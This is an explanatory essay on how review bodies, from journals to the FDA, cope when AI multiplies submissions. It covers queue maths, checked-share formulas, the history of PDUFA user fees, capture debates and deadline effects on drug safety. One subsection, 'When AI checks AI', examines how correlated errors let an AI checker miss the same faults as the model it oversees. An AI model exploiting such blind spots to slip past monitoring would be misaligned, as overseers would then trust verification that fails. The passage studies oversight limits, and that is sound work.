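# How oversight capacity can scale when AI speeds up the work it oversees

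## What happens when work arrives faster than it can be reviewed

A review body is any organisation or group that must judge a piece of work before others accept, release or rely on it. Examples include drug regulators, patent offices, scientific journals, the engineers who approve changes to a company's software and the government institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each depends on a limited supply of expert attention. AI has made the work they review, such as research papers, computer code, mathematical proofs and candidate drugs, much easier to produce.

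*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions might limit AI-made submissions, cites figures from research and patenting. In a set of more than two million preprints (papers posted publicly before journal review), researchers produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers once they had started using large language models, and the gain varied with their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November number, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. The patent increase is from a single month, which is too short to establish a trend, but the preprint data are much broader.

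The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that AI may make it much easier to find promising drug molecules but does little to shorten the time needed to prove that a drug works in real patients at the right dose. Regulators then have more candidates to judge, while companies press for shorter or smaller trials. Someone must still answer for each decision, and an examiner or editor who approves a bad submission cannot blame the AI system that wrote it.

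Throughput is the number of cases a review body decides in a given time, and rigor is how reliably it finds the faults it is meant to find. A body can usually gain some throughput by reviewing less rigorously, and outsiders will struggle to notice because careless and careful approvals look the same in the records. Capture means that a review body's decisions or priorities shift toward the interests of those it reviews. It becomes a worry when applicants supply the extra capacity, whether as money, staff or tools.

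### How the FDA reviews a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale. The company first submits its animal tests and a plan for human trials, and the agency judges whether it is reasonably safe to proceed. Phase 1 trials look for side effects, usually in 20 to 80 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for early signs that the drug works, in a few dozen to about 300 patients, and Phase 3 trials usually enrol several hundred to about 3,000. The company then files a new drug application containing all the data, and the agency has 60 days to refuse it as incomplete. According to the FDA's *Step 4* guide, each member of the review team takes one section: a medical officer and a statistician read the clinical data, a pharmacologist reads the animal data, and a supervisor in each discipline reviews the work again. Inspectors visit trial sites to look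 for invented or withheld data. The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The agency aims to act on at least 90% of standard applications within 10 months of receiving them. Its goal is six months for priority drugs, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes as generally those that offer a significant improvement for a serious condition.

Nearly every review step takes hours from a particular kind of specialist, so adding a statistician will not help if the pharmacologists are behind. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical study of human review under load, therefore treats capacity as the hours of the scarcest reviewing layer rather than total headcount.

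### The queue

Applications arrive at some rate, wait, take up reviewers' time and leave with a decision. The cases that applicants have submitted and the body has not yet decided are its backlog. A simple relation, Little's law, connects the size of the backlog to the delay:

cases in progress = arrival rate × average time each case takes

John Little published a proof of Little's law in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short version. If N cases arrive during a period of length T, and A is the area under a graph of the number of cases in the system over that period, then the average number in progress is A/T. Each case adds one to the graph for as long as it is in the system, so A is also the total time that all the cases spent there, and the average time per case is A/N. The arrival rate is N/T, and (N/T) × (A/N) = A/T, so the arrival rate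 times the average time per case equals the average number in progress. The proof doesn't depend on the order of service or on steady arrivals, and the law applies separately to each class of case, such as priority and standard drugs.

A regulator that receives 10 applications a month and spends an average of 10 months on each will have 100 in progress, which is not in itself a sign of a problem. To have only 60 in progress without turning anyone away, it has to cut the average to six months.

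The length of the wait depends on how close arrivals come to capacity. For example, a body might be able to decide 100 cases a month. In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random, take random amounts of work and go through a single server, and the average time in the system is 1/(capacity − arrivals). At 90 arrivals a month, the average is 0.1 month, or about three days, with nine cases in progress. At 99 arrivals, it is a full month, with 99 in progress. A 10% increase in work makes the delay ten times longer, even though the reviewers still keep up on average. This happens because random arrivals bunch together, and reviewers cannot save idle time from quiet days for busy ones.

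Now suppose AI doubles the original 90 arrivals a month to 180. The backlog no longer reaches a steady state. It grows by 80 cases a month and reaches 960 after a year, so a new case waits 9.6 months. A case that arrives a month later waits 10.4 months. If the body doubled its capacity to 200 cases a month after that first year, the backlog would shrink by only 20 cases a month and take four years to clear.

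Rework, meaning repeat review caused by incomplete or faulty submissions, can also overload reviewers even when the number of new cases doesn't grow. If one decision in ten sends a case back for another round, 90 new cases a month lead to 100 reviews a month, and the body with the three-day turnaround has no spare capacity.

AI can speed up review, but reviewers lose some of the time saved when missed errors come back. Bartolucci and Vivo count both the human time spent checking an AI draft and the expected time spent on those errors. In their illustration, a case takes one hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour, but 15% of cases return later and take about 2.3 more hours on average, which brings the overall average to 0.85 hours per case. At that rate, the body described above could decide about 118 cases a month instead of 100. With 180 arriving, its backlog would still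 grow by 62 a month. To stop the growth, AI-assisted review would have to take less than 56% of the manual time. AI can also make cases wait longer, because a few very long cases delay those behind them. In the same illustration, it lengthens the average wait whenever the manual workload is below about 76% of capacity, even though it shortens the average task.

### When no backlog appears

An overloaded reviewing body may turn cases away instead of letting a long queue build up. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that returned a paper without review, explaining that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace." The journal at least told the author that nobody had reviewed the paper. A more worrying possibility is that a body keeps deciding every case on time but checks each one less thoroughly.

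Even a conscientious reviewer might check less as the queue fills, because a minute spent on one item delays every item behind it. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo, the best policy is to skip any item whose apparent risk of error falls below θ/(κK), where θ is the value of reviewer time under congestion, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors and K is the loss from an error that gets through. Congestion raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one of their worked cases, a shift toward riskier material moves the threshold from about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer now skips items with nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong, just when such items have become more common. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, because the reviewer in the model judges the risk correctly.

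Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, a labour economics paper, puts the squeeze into a formula for the checked share, the fraction of output that receives a real check by a person or a machine:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity / human load)

Here m is the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume. Human load is the number of items multiplied by the human effort each one takes, and the checked share cannot exceed 1. With m at 0.2 and enough people for half the load, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the volume doubles and the number of people stays the same, the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Doubling the volume from 100 items to 200 therefore triples the number of unchecked items, from 40 to 120.

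The checked share then depends on m, which varies enormously between fields. If m is 1, the share stays at 1 however much work arrives. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that programs can verify software output and that errors there surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) draw a similar line between "easy" and "shaky" verification in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. A mathematical proof is easy to verify because checking it takes far less work than finding it. Their example of shaky verification is thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Drug review involves a great deal of shaky verification, and the delay comes as much from waiting for effects to appear in patients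 as from the reviewers' own work.

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider the person who approves changes on a software team. They compare G, the rate at which the system generates decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. Verifying a change means working out what it does, why, and how it might fail. While G stays at or below H, an approval reflects understanding. Once G passes some multiple of H, the reviewer has too little time to verify each decision, and approval becomes a ritual. The reviewer keeps signing off based on signals such as passing automated tests. They add that more automated tests can make this worse, because each one gives a hurried reviewer another easy signal to accept instead of reading the code.

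That seems to conflict with the checked-share formula, in which a higher m always helps, but both can be right. A test suite can show that code passes the tests somebody wrote, but not that those were the right tests. More automation catches more of the serious faults that fall within its coverage, but a reviewer who relies on a passing result stops looking for the faults outside it, which only the reviewer could find. Romanchuk and Bondar's claim of a sharp threshold, which they call a phase transition, is harder to accept. The reviewers in *Queue & AI* reduce their effort gradually, and the sudden break seems to come mainly from treating verification as all or nothing.

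These are theoretical models. Romanchuk and Bondar have not estimated where their threshold lies, and Gan says explicitly that the checked-share formula gives a limit on capacity, not an error rate. Some data are consistent with the models. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, Gan found that reviews kept pace with submissions at about four per paper from 2021 onward, but after 2022 the reviews grew shorter and reviewers reported less confidence in them. An organiser who counted only reviews per paper would have seen no problem. Still, shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, and these figures don't measure what reviewers missed.

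### When AI checks AI

Catalini and colleagues argue that using a second AI system to check the first, an obvious response when human attention is the bottleneck, can create false confidence. Checking becomes easier, so the share of work counted as verified rises or holds steady. But if the checker has the same blind spots as the system that did the work, it will tend to miss the same faults, and reliability can fall without any drop in the verified share.

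The size of the effect depends on how often two checkers miss the same thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of shared misses as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. With independent errors, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With as much overlap as possible the figure is 5%, and the second checker adds nothing. Put in a correlation of 0.25, which is what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text answers of different models, and the result is about 2.1%. The weaker checker then exposes some 57% of the better one's errors, where independence would have promised 90%.

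The correlation comes from an experiment on 15 models with freely downloadable weights, across five sets of true and false claims. Pairing models from different families, a common precaution, helped very little. When the researchers used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations, mixing families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared misses only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared misses rose slightly. The models judged fixed claims that none of them had written, and a checker reading another model's own work may share more of its errors.

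AI checkers may keep missing the same errors as the AI they check, even as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among individually accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. Still, the rate of shared misses can never exceed the error rate of the better checker, so a very accurate AI checker is worth having even if its errors overlap heavily with the maker's. Multiplying the two error rates is the wrong way to estimate shared misses, because it assumes the errors are independent.

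### The available responses

A review body with more work than it can handle can add reviewers, funded by taxes or applicant fees. It can set deadlines, which speed up decisions but don't add reviewer hours. It can refuse weak or incomplete files before anyone reads them in full, or approve applications conditionally on partial evidence and require the rest later. It can automate some of the checking, as the FDA has tried to do with AI tools since 2025, or delegate it to outside experts or the applicants. It can also slow the inflow by capping submissions or charging for them.

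Naito gives a reason to treat slowing the inflow of work separately from other remedies. Review is substantive only while the load, meaning the number of items multiplied by the reviewer time each needs, stays within the time available. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, doubling capacity once postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. By contrast, halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. Steady hiring helps, but compounding load still overtakes capacity that grows linearly.

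Review capacity may not be limited to linear growth. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, and Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members. In that year, at least, the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers. But the conference could recruit from 75,000 authors, while a drug regulator cannot recruit its applicants as reviewers. The headcount also doesn't measure how many hours or how much experience each new reviewer brings.

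The preprint server arXiv limits each person to two submissions a month. In *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, Jones (2026) credits that decision with sharpening the debate over how to protect the scientific literature. The cap's great advantage is that no reviewer has to judge anything, but this also means it holds back a third paper however careful it is. Naito proposes a more elaborate version that prices submissions by countable features, such as the length of a patent application and the number of its claims. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, this pricing delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most runs, that advantage disappeared if the effect of pricing on load wore off within about six years.

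## User fees and the drug backlog of 1992

The FDA tackled its backlog by charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In the late 1980s, a new drug application spent a median of 29 months at the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). Some patients died waiting for drugs still under review, and the FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million. The agency blamed a shortage of scientists, and Congress had not given it the money to hire more.

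For more than 20 years, the FDA had wanted to charge user fees, which are payments from applicants that fund the agency reviewing their applications. Drug companies generally objected because they feared that the Treasury would use the money to pay down federal debt. They dropped their objections in 1992, when the FDA agreed to target times for its reviews and the companies received a promise that the fees would supplement public funding. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) that year.

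### The bargain

In 1993 companies paid fees on applications, factories and products, and each type of fee supplied a third of the revenue. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) gives the first rates as $100,000 for an application with clinical data, $36,080 a year for a factory and $6,000 a year for a product. If delay cost a company $10 million a month, it recovered the application fee when its review ended about seven hours sooner.

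The rates have risen steeply since then. For fiscal 2027, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4.6 million for an application with clinical data, half that for one without, and $416,857 a year for each approved product. The factory fee no longer exists. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask for a waiver on its first application.

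Companies pay the application fee on submission. If the FDA refuses to accept a file because it is incomplete, the company gets 75% back and loses about $1.15 million. If the FDA accepts the file but later rejects the application, the company can resubmit it without paying again. The fee therefore discourages incomplete submissions but adds no charge for rework, although the cost of delay still gives companies a reason to avoid extra rounds of review.

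More applications don't automatically bring the FDA more money. The law sets a base for total fee revenue, about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027, and the FDA sets fee rates based on the total and the number of applications it expects, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Under the rules in the Federal Register (2025), application fees supply 20% of the revenue and yearly product fees supply the other 80%. If applications doubled and the total stayed the same, the fee for each application would roughly halve, and the FDA would have twice the work for the same money. Since 2002, Congress has let the agency adjust the total for workload, so revenue follows the number of applications, but only after a delay.

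Congress wrote conditions known as triggers into the law to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only while public funding, both for drug review and for the whole agency, stays at or above its level before the law, adjusted for inflation. In 2007 Congress added a "reverse trigger", which reduces the fees by up to $65 million if public funding rises above its 2008 level.

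The triggers protect the level of public funding, but that didn't maintain staffing. Between 1992 and 2007, public funding for the FDA's human drug programme rose from $233 million to $265 million in constant dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. The number of staff it paid for fell from 2,390 to 1,772, or about 26%. The cost of each publicly funded job had risen much faster than inflation, so an inflation-adjusted minimum didn't make up the difference.

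The law also restricts what the fees can pay for. At first they could fund only the work between a company's submission and the FDA's decision. The 1997 renewal allowed them to fund advice to companies from the start of human testing. In 2002 Congress extended the fees to earlier laboratory and animal work, and to as much as three years of safety monitoring after approval. It removed the three-year limit in 2007.

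In return, the FDA accepted target times for acting on applications. These goals are in letters from the FDA commissioner to Congress, not in the statute. For fiscal 1994, the goal was to act on 55% of new applications within 12 months. By 1997, it had risen to 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. The FDA later cut the standard goal to its present 10 months. The FDA meets a goal by sending a decision letter on time, whether the letter approves the application or lists its faults.

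The authority to collect fees expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022, and each renewal comes with a new set of goals.

### What happened to approval times

Median approval times fell quickly, as these figures from the Congressional Research Service show.

| Year of approval | Priority drugs (months) | Standard drugs (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
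| 1995 | 7.9 | 18.7 |
| 1997 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| 2000 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 2002 | 19.1 | 15.3 |
| 2006 | 6.0 | 13.0 |

The FDA attributed the 2002 spike to an "imbalance between resources and workload". It approved only 11 priority drugs that year, so a few slow cases could also have raised the median a lot.

The agency credits the improvement to the staff that the fees paid for, but the human drug programme's total staff grew by only 39 between 1992 and 1998, from 2,390 to 2,429. The fees supported 470 people by 1998, while publicly funded staff had fallen by 431. Approval times for standard drugs dropped by more than half between 1993 and 1998. Spending grew by about 17% after inflation, which is hardly enough to explain a change of that size.

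Some of the speedup probably came from moving staff to new-drug review. These totals cover the whole human drug programme, including generic drugs, so the number of people working on new drugs may have grown while the total stayed the same. The deadlines gave managers a reason to move staff, and the fee rules ensured that the new money went to new-drug review. According to the Congressional Research Service, applications also improved because FDA staff could use fee money to advise companies before they submitted. Fees, deadlines and early advice arrived close together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

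To estimate how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, Berndt and colleagues studied 662 new drugs and biological products that companies submitted between fiscal 1980 and 2002 and the FDA later approved. Their regression on the logarithm of approval time controlled for priority status, rare-disease status, the type of illness, the time spent in human testing and whether the applicant was American. With those factors held constant, approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the law. The decline sped up by 7.6 percentage points a year in the first five-year period and by 3.6 points in the second.

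Next they set the law's effect to zero and ran the model again. Without PDUFA, the predicted average would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. With it, the average fell to 14.2. The law's share of the decline is therefore

(20.4 − 14.2) / (24.2 − 14.2) = 62%

For 1991 to 1997 alone, the share is 80%.

The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without PDUFA. It also includes the effects of any other changes at the FDA after 1992 that the regression doesn't capture, because there was no comparable agency without fees to use as a control. When Berndt and colleagues accounted for periods in which the FDA had no confirmed commissioner, most versions of their model showed a larger effect from PDUFA, but they considered those results fragile.

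The finding that progress slowed after 1997 also calls for caution. The model's predicted average jumps from 14.8 months in 1997 to 17.6 in 1998, even though the median for standard drugs fell from 15 months to 12. The jump seems to occur because the model measures each period's effect from 1992 instead of joining the two periods. This affects the year-by-year estimates more than the overall result, and it seems fair to say that the law accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the decline.

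The FDA was acting on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, but only 14% of the standard drugs in the sample won approval within 12 months during the first five-year period, and 20% during the second. For the others, the FDA sent a letter listing deficiencies, the company worked to fix them, and a new round of review began. One drug in ten took 42 months or longer in the first period. A review body that reports only how often it meets its deadlines can therefore appear fast even when applicants wait years for approval.

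### Whether the speed was worth it

Faster approval helps patients if the drugs are safe and effective. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) tried to measure the gains from speed and the losses from unsafe drugs in the same units. Philipson had been an adviser to the FDA commissioner.

They first predicted how much later each drug would have reached the market without PDUFA. For 284 drugs with sales data, they pushed the sales back by that delay and calculated how much value would have been lost. The companies' share of that value, which is sales minus production costs and fees, came to about $11 billion to $13 billion. The patients' share is the difference between what a drug is worth to them and its price, and nobody can observe that difference directly.

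Philipson and colleagues therefore made assumptions about pricing. If a company charges everyone the same price and demand follows a straight line, buyers gain half as much as the company does while the patent lasts, and more once cheap generic copies arrive. The total benefit is then $31 billion. If the company can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, buyers gain nothing until the patent expires, and the total is $18 billion. Dividing these totals by $100,000, one estimate of the value of a year of life, gives the main result of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years gained.

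The life-years are a dollar estimate of benefits converted at an assumed value per life-year, not a count based on patients who lived longer, so the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Philipson and colleagues cite a range of $100,000 to $300,000 per life-year. At $300,000, the same benefits equal only about 60,000 to 103,000 life-years.

To estimate the losses, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under PDUFA and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the law caused all of these withdrawals and that the drugs had no benefit. Even so, they put the loss at no more than about 56,000 life-years. They also found that 2% to 3% of approved drugs left the market both before and after the law, with no statistically significant difference.

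A reply published in 2024 argued that a single drug overturns this result. Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues had used reports sent to the FDA, which miss most injuries, to estimate that Vioxx caused 1,349 deaths. The reply instead used a study of patients in a large Californian health plan. Scaled up to all US prescriptions, that study implied 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, 44% of them fatal. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, that comes to between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years lost. The reply valued this loss at $32 billion to $232 billion, more than the highest estimate of PDUFA's benefits.

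The reply is right that 56,000 was never a safe upper limit, but it doesn't follow that PDUFA did more harm than good. That would be true only if a slower FDA would have kept Vioxx off the market, which the reply concedes is unclear. Vioxx was on sale for about five years. If the law only brought approval forward by six months, and use was steady, roughly a tenth of the harm would be due to the earlier start, or about 63,000 to 100,000 life-years. That is well below the law's gains if a life-year is valued at $100,000, and about equal to them at $300,000. Whether the law did more good than harm therefore depends on the value placed on a life-year and on a guess about what the FDA would have done with more time.

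Vioxx also shows why a stable withdrawal rate is weak evidence of safety. The rate counts every drug equally, whether millions of people take it or hardly anyone does. One missed fault in a very popular drug can cancel out the benefits of many quick and correct decisions.

### How companies negotiate the goals

FDA officials and company representatives negotiate the fees and the goals before each renewal. The administration's 2022 letter to Congress, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), describes the goals as developed by the FDA in consultation with the regulated industry. Until 2007 the law didn't require the agency to include consumer groups in these discussions.

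Industry still had far more access than other groups in the talks for 2028–2032. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 meetings between the agency and industry from 4 November 2025 to 8 January 2026. By 9 January, the agency had held three with patient groups, consumer groups and other outsiders. The count exaggerates the gap, because the industry talks ran in parallel groups on subjects such as finance, manufacturing and safety monitoring. But companies used their meetings to make proposals and counterproposals on the fee formula and on how reviews should run, while the other groups mostly discussed existing programmes.

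In April 2026, the FDA gave consumer advocates an overview of an agreement that had already been drafted. The advocates raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). The FDA recorded that a half-hour meeting in May confirmed the end of negotiations with industry. The agenda for the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026), where the agency presented the proposals in September, lists trade association officials alongside agency staff.

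These deals now cover much more than they did in 1992, when the goals were mainly about review times. The letter for 2023–2027 ran to 71 pages, which the trade publication Pink Sheet called "goal inflation" in *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments*. It included FDA commitments on hiring, information technology and digital health. Companies now have a say in much of how the agency runs its drug programme.

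### Is this capture?

Critics of user fees make several different claims, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The most serious is that companies buy approvals.

The payment rules give the FDA little reason to favour any particular drug. A company pays when it submits an application and gets no refund if the FDA refuses it, whereas a patent applicant owes some fees only if the office grants the patent. An approved drug does bring in a yearly product fee, but the law fixes the total, so one more product mainly divides the same amount among more payers. Consistent with this, most drugs under PDUFA did not win approval within the first review period. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that strongly supports the fees, objects in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the FDA at first rejects too many applications that it eventually approves.

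Rare-disease drugs are usually exempt from the application fee, so they offer a rough test of whether paying it buys better treatment. If it does, exempt drugs should take longer to approve. Berndt and colleagues found no significant difference in approval times after accounting for priority status. The test is weak because their sample includes years before the fees existed and they measured speed, not leniency.

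A general bias toward approval would be harder to detect, because it wouldn't depend on who paid for which application, and nearly every large company pays, which leaves no good comparison group. FDA staff have reported pressure to meet the deadlines, and the safety of drugs approved just before a deadline is a separate concern. Defenders reply that the deadlines corrected an existing bias against approval. Berndt and colleagues cite a long line of researchers who argue that FDA staff fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, because Congress punishes the visible mistake. That may be true, but a deal with industry would still have changed how the agency weighs its errors.

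There is much better evidence that fees set the agency's priorities, and in a sense Congress designed them to. In fiscal 2008, fees funded 58% of the FDA's work on drugs before approval and 25.3% of its work afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The triggers added to this effect, because the FDA had to protect its public spending on new-drug review to keep the fees. With a flat budget and growing duties, it had less left for everything else. Critics say the review of generic drugs was among the work that suffered.

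The fee rules were more troubling for safety monitoring. For the first ten years, fees could pay for reviewing drugs before approval but not for any monitoring once they were on the market. In 2002 Congress allowed fees to pay for monitoring, but only for drugs approved after 1 October of that year. Vioxx had gone on sale in 1999, so fees could speed its approval but could not pay anyone to watch for heart attacks afterwards. The FDA did have public money for that work, and more staff might not have caught the problem sooner.

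Congress did act on the imbalance. The 2002 renewal let the FDA double the number of staff who monitor side effects, and the 2007 renewal added $225 million over five years for drug safety. Patients, as well as companies, wanted faster decisions. But the fees can still be used to steer the agency, and the companies take part in negotiations whenever Congress renews them. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the companies' negotiators were asking why the FDA's fee-funded payroll had risen in a year of large staff cuts. That was a reasonable question, since their fees fund the payroll, but it also meant that regulated companies were questioning how their regulator pays its staff.

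The remaining worry is that dependence on fees weakens the agency over time. Fees made up 48% of human-drug funding in fiscal 2008 and 66% in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (February 2026). The 2023 figure includes fees that Congress added after 2008 on generic drugs, copies of biological medicines and over-the-counter drugs, so the makers of new drugs do not supply the full 66%.

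After GAO's inflation adjustment, public funding for human drugs grew by about 55% between 2008 and 2023 while fee income more than tripled, so fees did not replace public money over this period. Staff in the drug programme rose from 2,996 in 2008 to 7,542 in 2024, which makes it hard to call the agency weaker. For decades before 1992, Congress had been unwilling to pay for more staff by itself. Critics reply that Congress might have paid more if fees had not relieved it of the need, which is plausible but very difficult to test.

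The five-year expiry is a more concrete weakness, because the agency badly needs each renewal and both Congress and the companies know it. In 2022 Congress was late with the renewal, and the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, told staff that the drug programme had about five weeks of fee money in reserve, according to RAPS. Without some assurance from Congress, the agency would have had to start notifying fee-funded employees that their jobs were at risk. *Lawmakers attach user fees to CR, plan to revisit riders after mid-terms* (Al-Faruque, 2022) reported that lawmakers reached a deal with four days to spare.

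Companies need the user fee program too, because a lapse would slow down their own reviews. Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either, as the government's staff cuts of 2025 showed. The record shows that others can put the FDA under pressure, but not that the agency has given in to companies on the merits of a drug because of its budget.

Officials disagree about how much this matters. Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* describes a conference at which Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, defended the fees as effective, while Grace Graham, an FDA deputy commissioner, called for reform to secure public trust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, notes that about 70% of new medicines now win their first approval in the United States, whereas in 1992 about 70% won it abroad. The fees are surely not the only cause of this reversal.

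For a body that faces a sudden rise in work, how fast it can add staff may matter more than the politics. Fees can supply money quickly, but an agency still has to find, train and keep specialists. Even as fee income tripled, the FDA's drug staff grew by about 6% a year between 2008 and 2024, a rate at which staff numbers take around 12 years to double. GAO also found that low pay and constant travel drove inspectors out, which reduced the number of clinical research and drug manufacturing inspections the agency could do.

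### The agreement for 2028–2032

In August 2026, the FDA released the proposed commitment letter for the next user fee agreement, which sets out the agency's goals for 2028–2032. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first user fee deal in thirty years that is shorter and cheaper than the one before it and provides for less hiring.

The proposal would cut base revenue by a net $48.3 million, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a summary by the law firm Akin. The cut is about 3% of the fiscal 2027 base. The FDA expects to save $56 million through administrative efficiencies and would spend $7.8 million on new positions. An outside contractor would assess the whole programme by March 2029, and the agency would then decide whether to adjust the fees.

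Eglovitch explains that the agreement would set money aside to restore the programme to roughly its fiscal 2025 staffing level, with adjustments for people the government dismissed. The FDA could use the money only to hire and keep drug-review staff. Industry negotiators had pressed for funding that reflects the agency's "realistic ability to hire staff" (Gingery, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). Companies clearly want enough reviewers to handle their applications, but they don't want to pay for empty posts.

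The review deadlines for new drugs stay the same, and most of the new procedures are meant to reduce rework. Companies could meet the FDA three to six months before submission to discuss their factories, since manufacturing faults are a common reason for rejection. If an inspection finds problems, the agency could extend its deadline once, by three months, to let the company fix them within the same review round, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Outside assessors would also study why first reviews end in rejection or delay. If these procedures work, they will free up reviewers' time without adding staff, but they also bring the FDA into closer contact with applicants before and during the review.

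Some of the changes reflect the government's priorities more than the industry's. A company would pay half the application fee if its application included data from at least one early-stage US trial that began after 1 October 2027. Only US-based companies could get the small-business waiver. These fee changes would need legislation.

AI seems to have a very small part in the PDUFA VIII agreement. AZBio's *FDA Takes The Next Step In The PDUFA VIII Process*, from an Arizona trade group, lists the use of AI in regulatory work among its themes, but neither Arnold & Porter's detailed summary nor Akin's list of dated commitments mentions any AI terms. The agreement appears to contain no specific plan for a surge in AI-designed drugs. If a surge comes, the FDA would have to rely on the ordinary workload adjustment and its ability to recruit.

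The main trade associations for drug and biotechnology companies support the agreement. Public comments closed on 16 October 2026, and the FDA is due to send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. Hobbs expects this to bring more oversight hearings but also a firmer defence of normal procedure at the FDA. A senior FDA official said the result was unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). Congress will decide the final wording (Holland & Knight, 2026) and must pass the law before the current authority to collect fees expires on 30 September 2027.

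## Review deadlines and drug safety

The FDA's review deadlines probably helped patients get new drugs sooner, but they may also have pushed the agency into approving some drugs before its reviewers were ready. Academics and FDA staff have argued about this since 2008. Both sides accept that approvals bunch up just before the deadline, but they disagree about whether those drugs are less safe.

### Why a deadline might make decisions worse

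Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), point out that everyone can see a missed deadline, and that missing too many could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. A bad approval usually takes years to come to light. In a 2017 study of 222 new drugs by Downing and colleagues, summarised in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, serious safety problems that emerged did so a median of 4.2 years after approval. An official who has doubts as the deadline arrives therefore has an immediate reason to approve the drug, while the harm that waiting might prevent is distant and uncertain.

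Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, turned this into a mathematical model. The regulator doesn't know how good a drug is, but evidence builds up during the review. After t months, the remaining uncertainty about the drug's quality, measured as a variance, is

V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where s is the uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how noisy the evidence is. If s is 1 and σ² is 10, uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5 over the first ten months, and then only to 0.45 over the next two. The regulator also keeps count of harmful events, and approves the drug once the overall picture is good enough that waiting for more evidence is no longer worthwhile.

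A deadline rewards the regulator for deciding on time, so the regulator accepts weaker evidence as the date approaches. Mistaken approvals become more common as the reward grows, sometimes exponentially. In the example above, cutting a 12-month review to ten months loses very little information. The bigger danger is that the reward leads the regulator to approve drugs when the evidence is doubtful.

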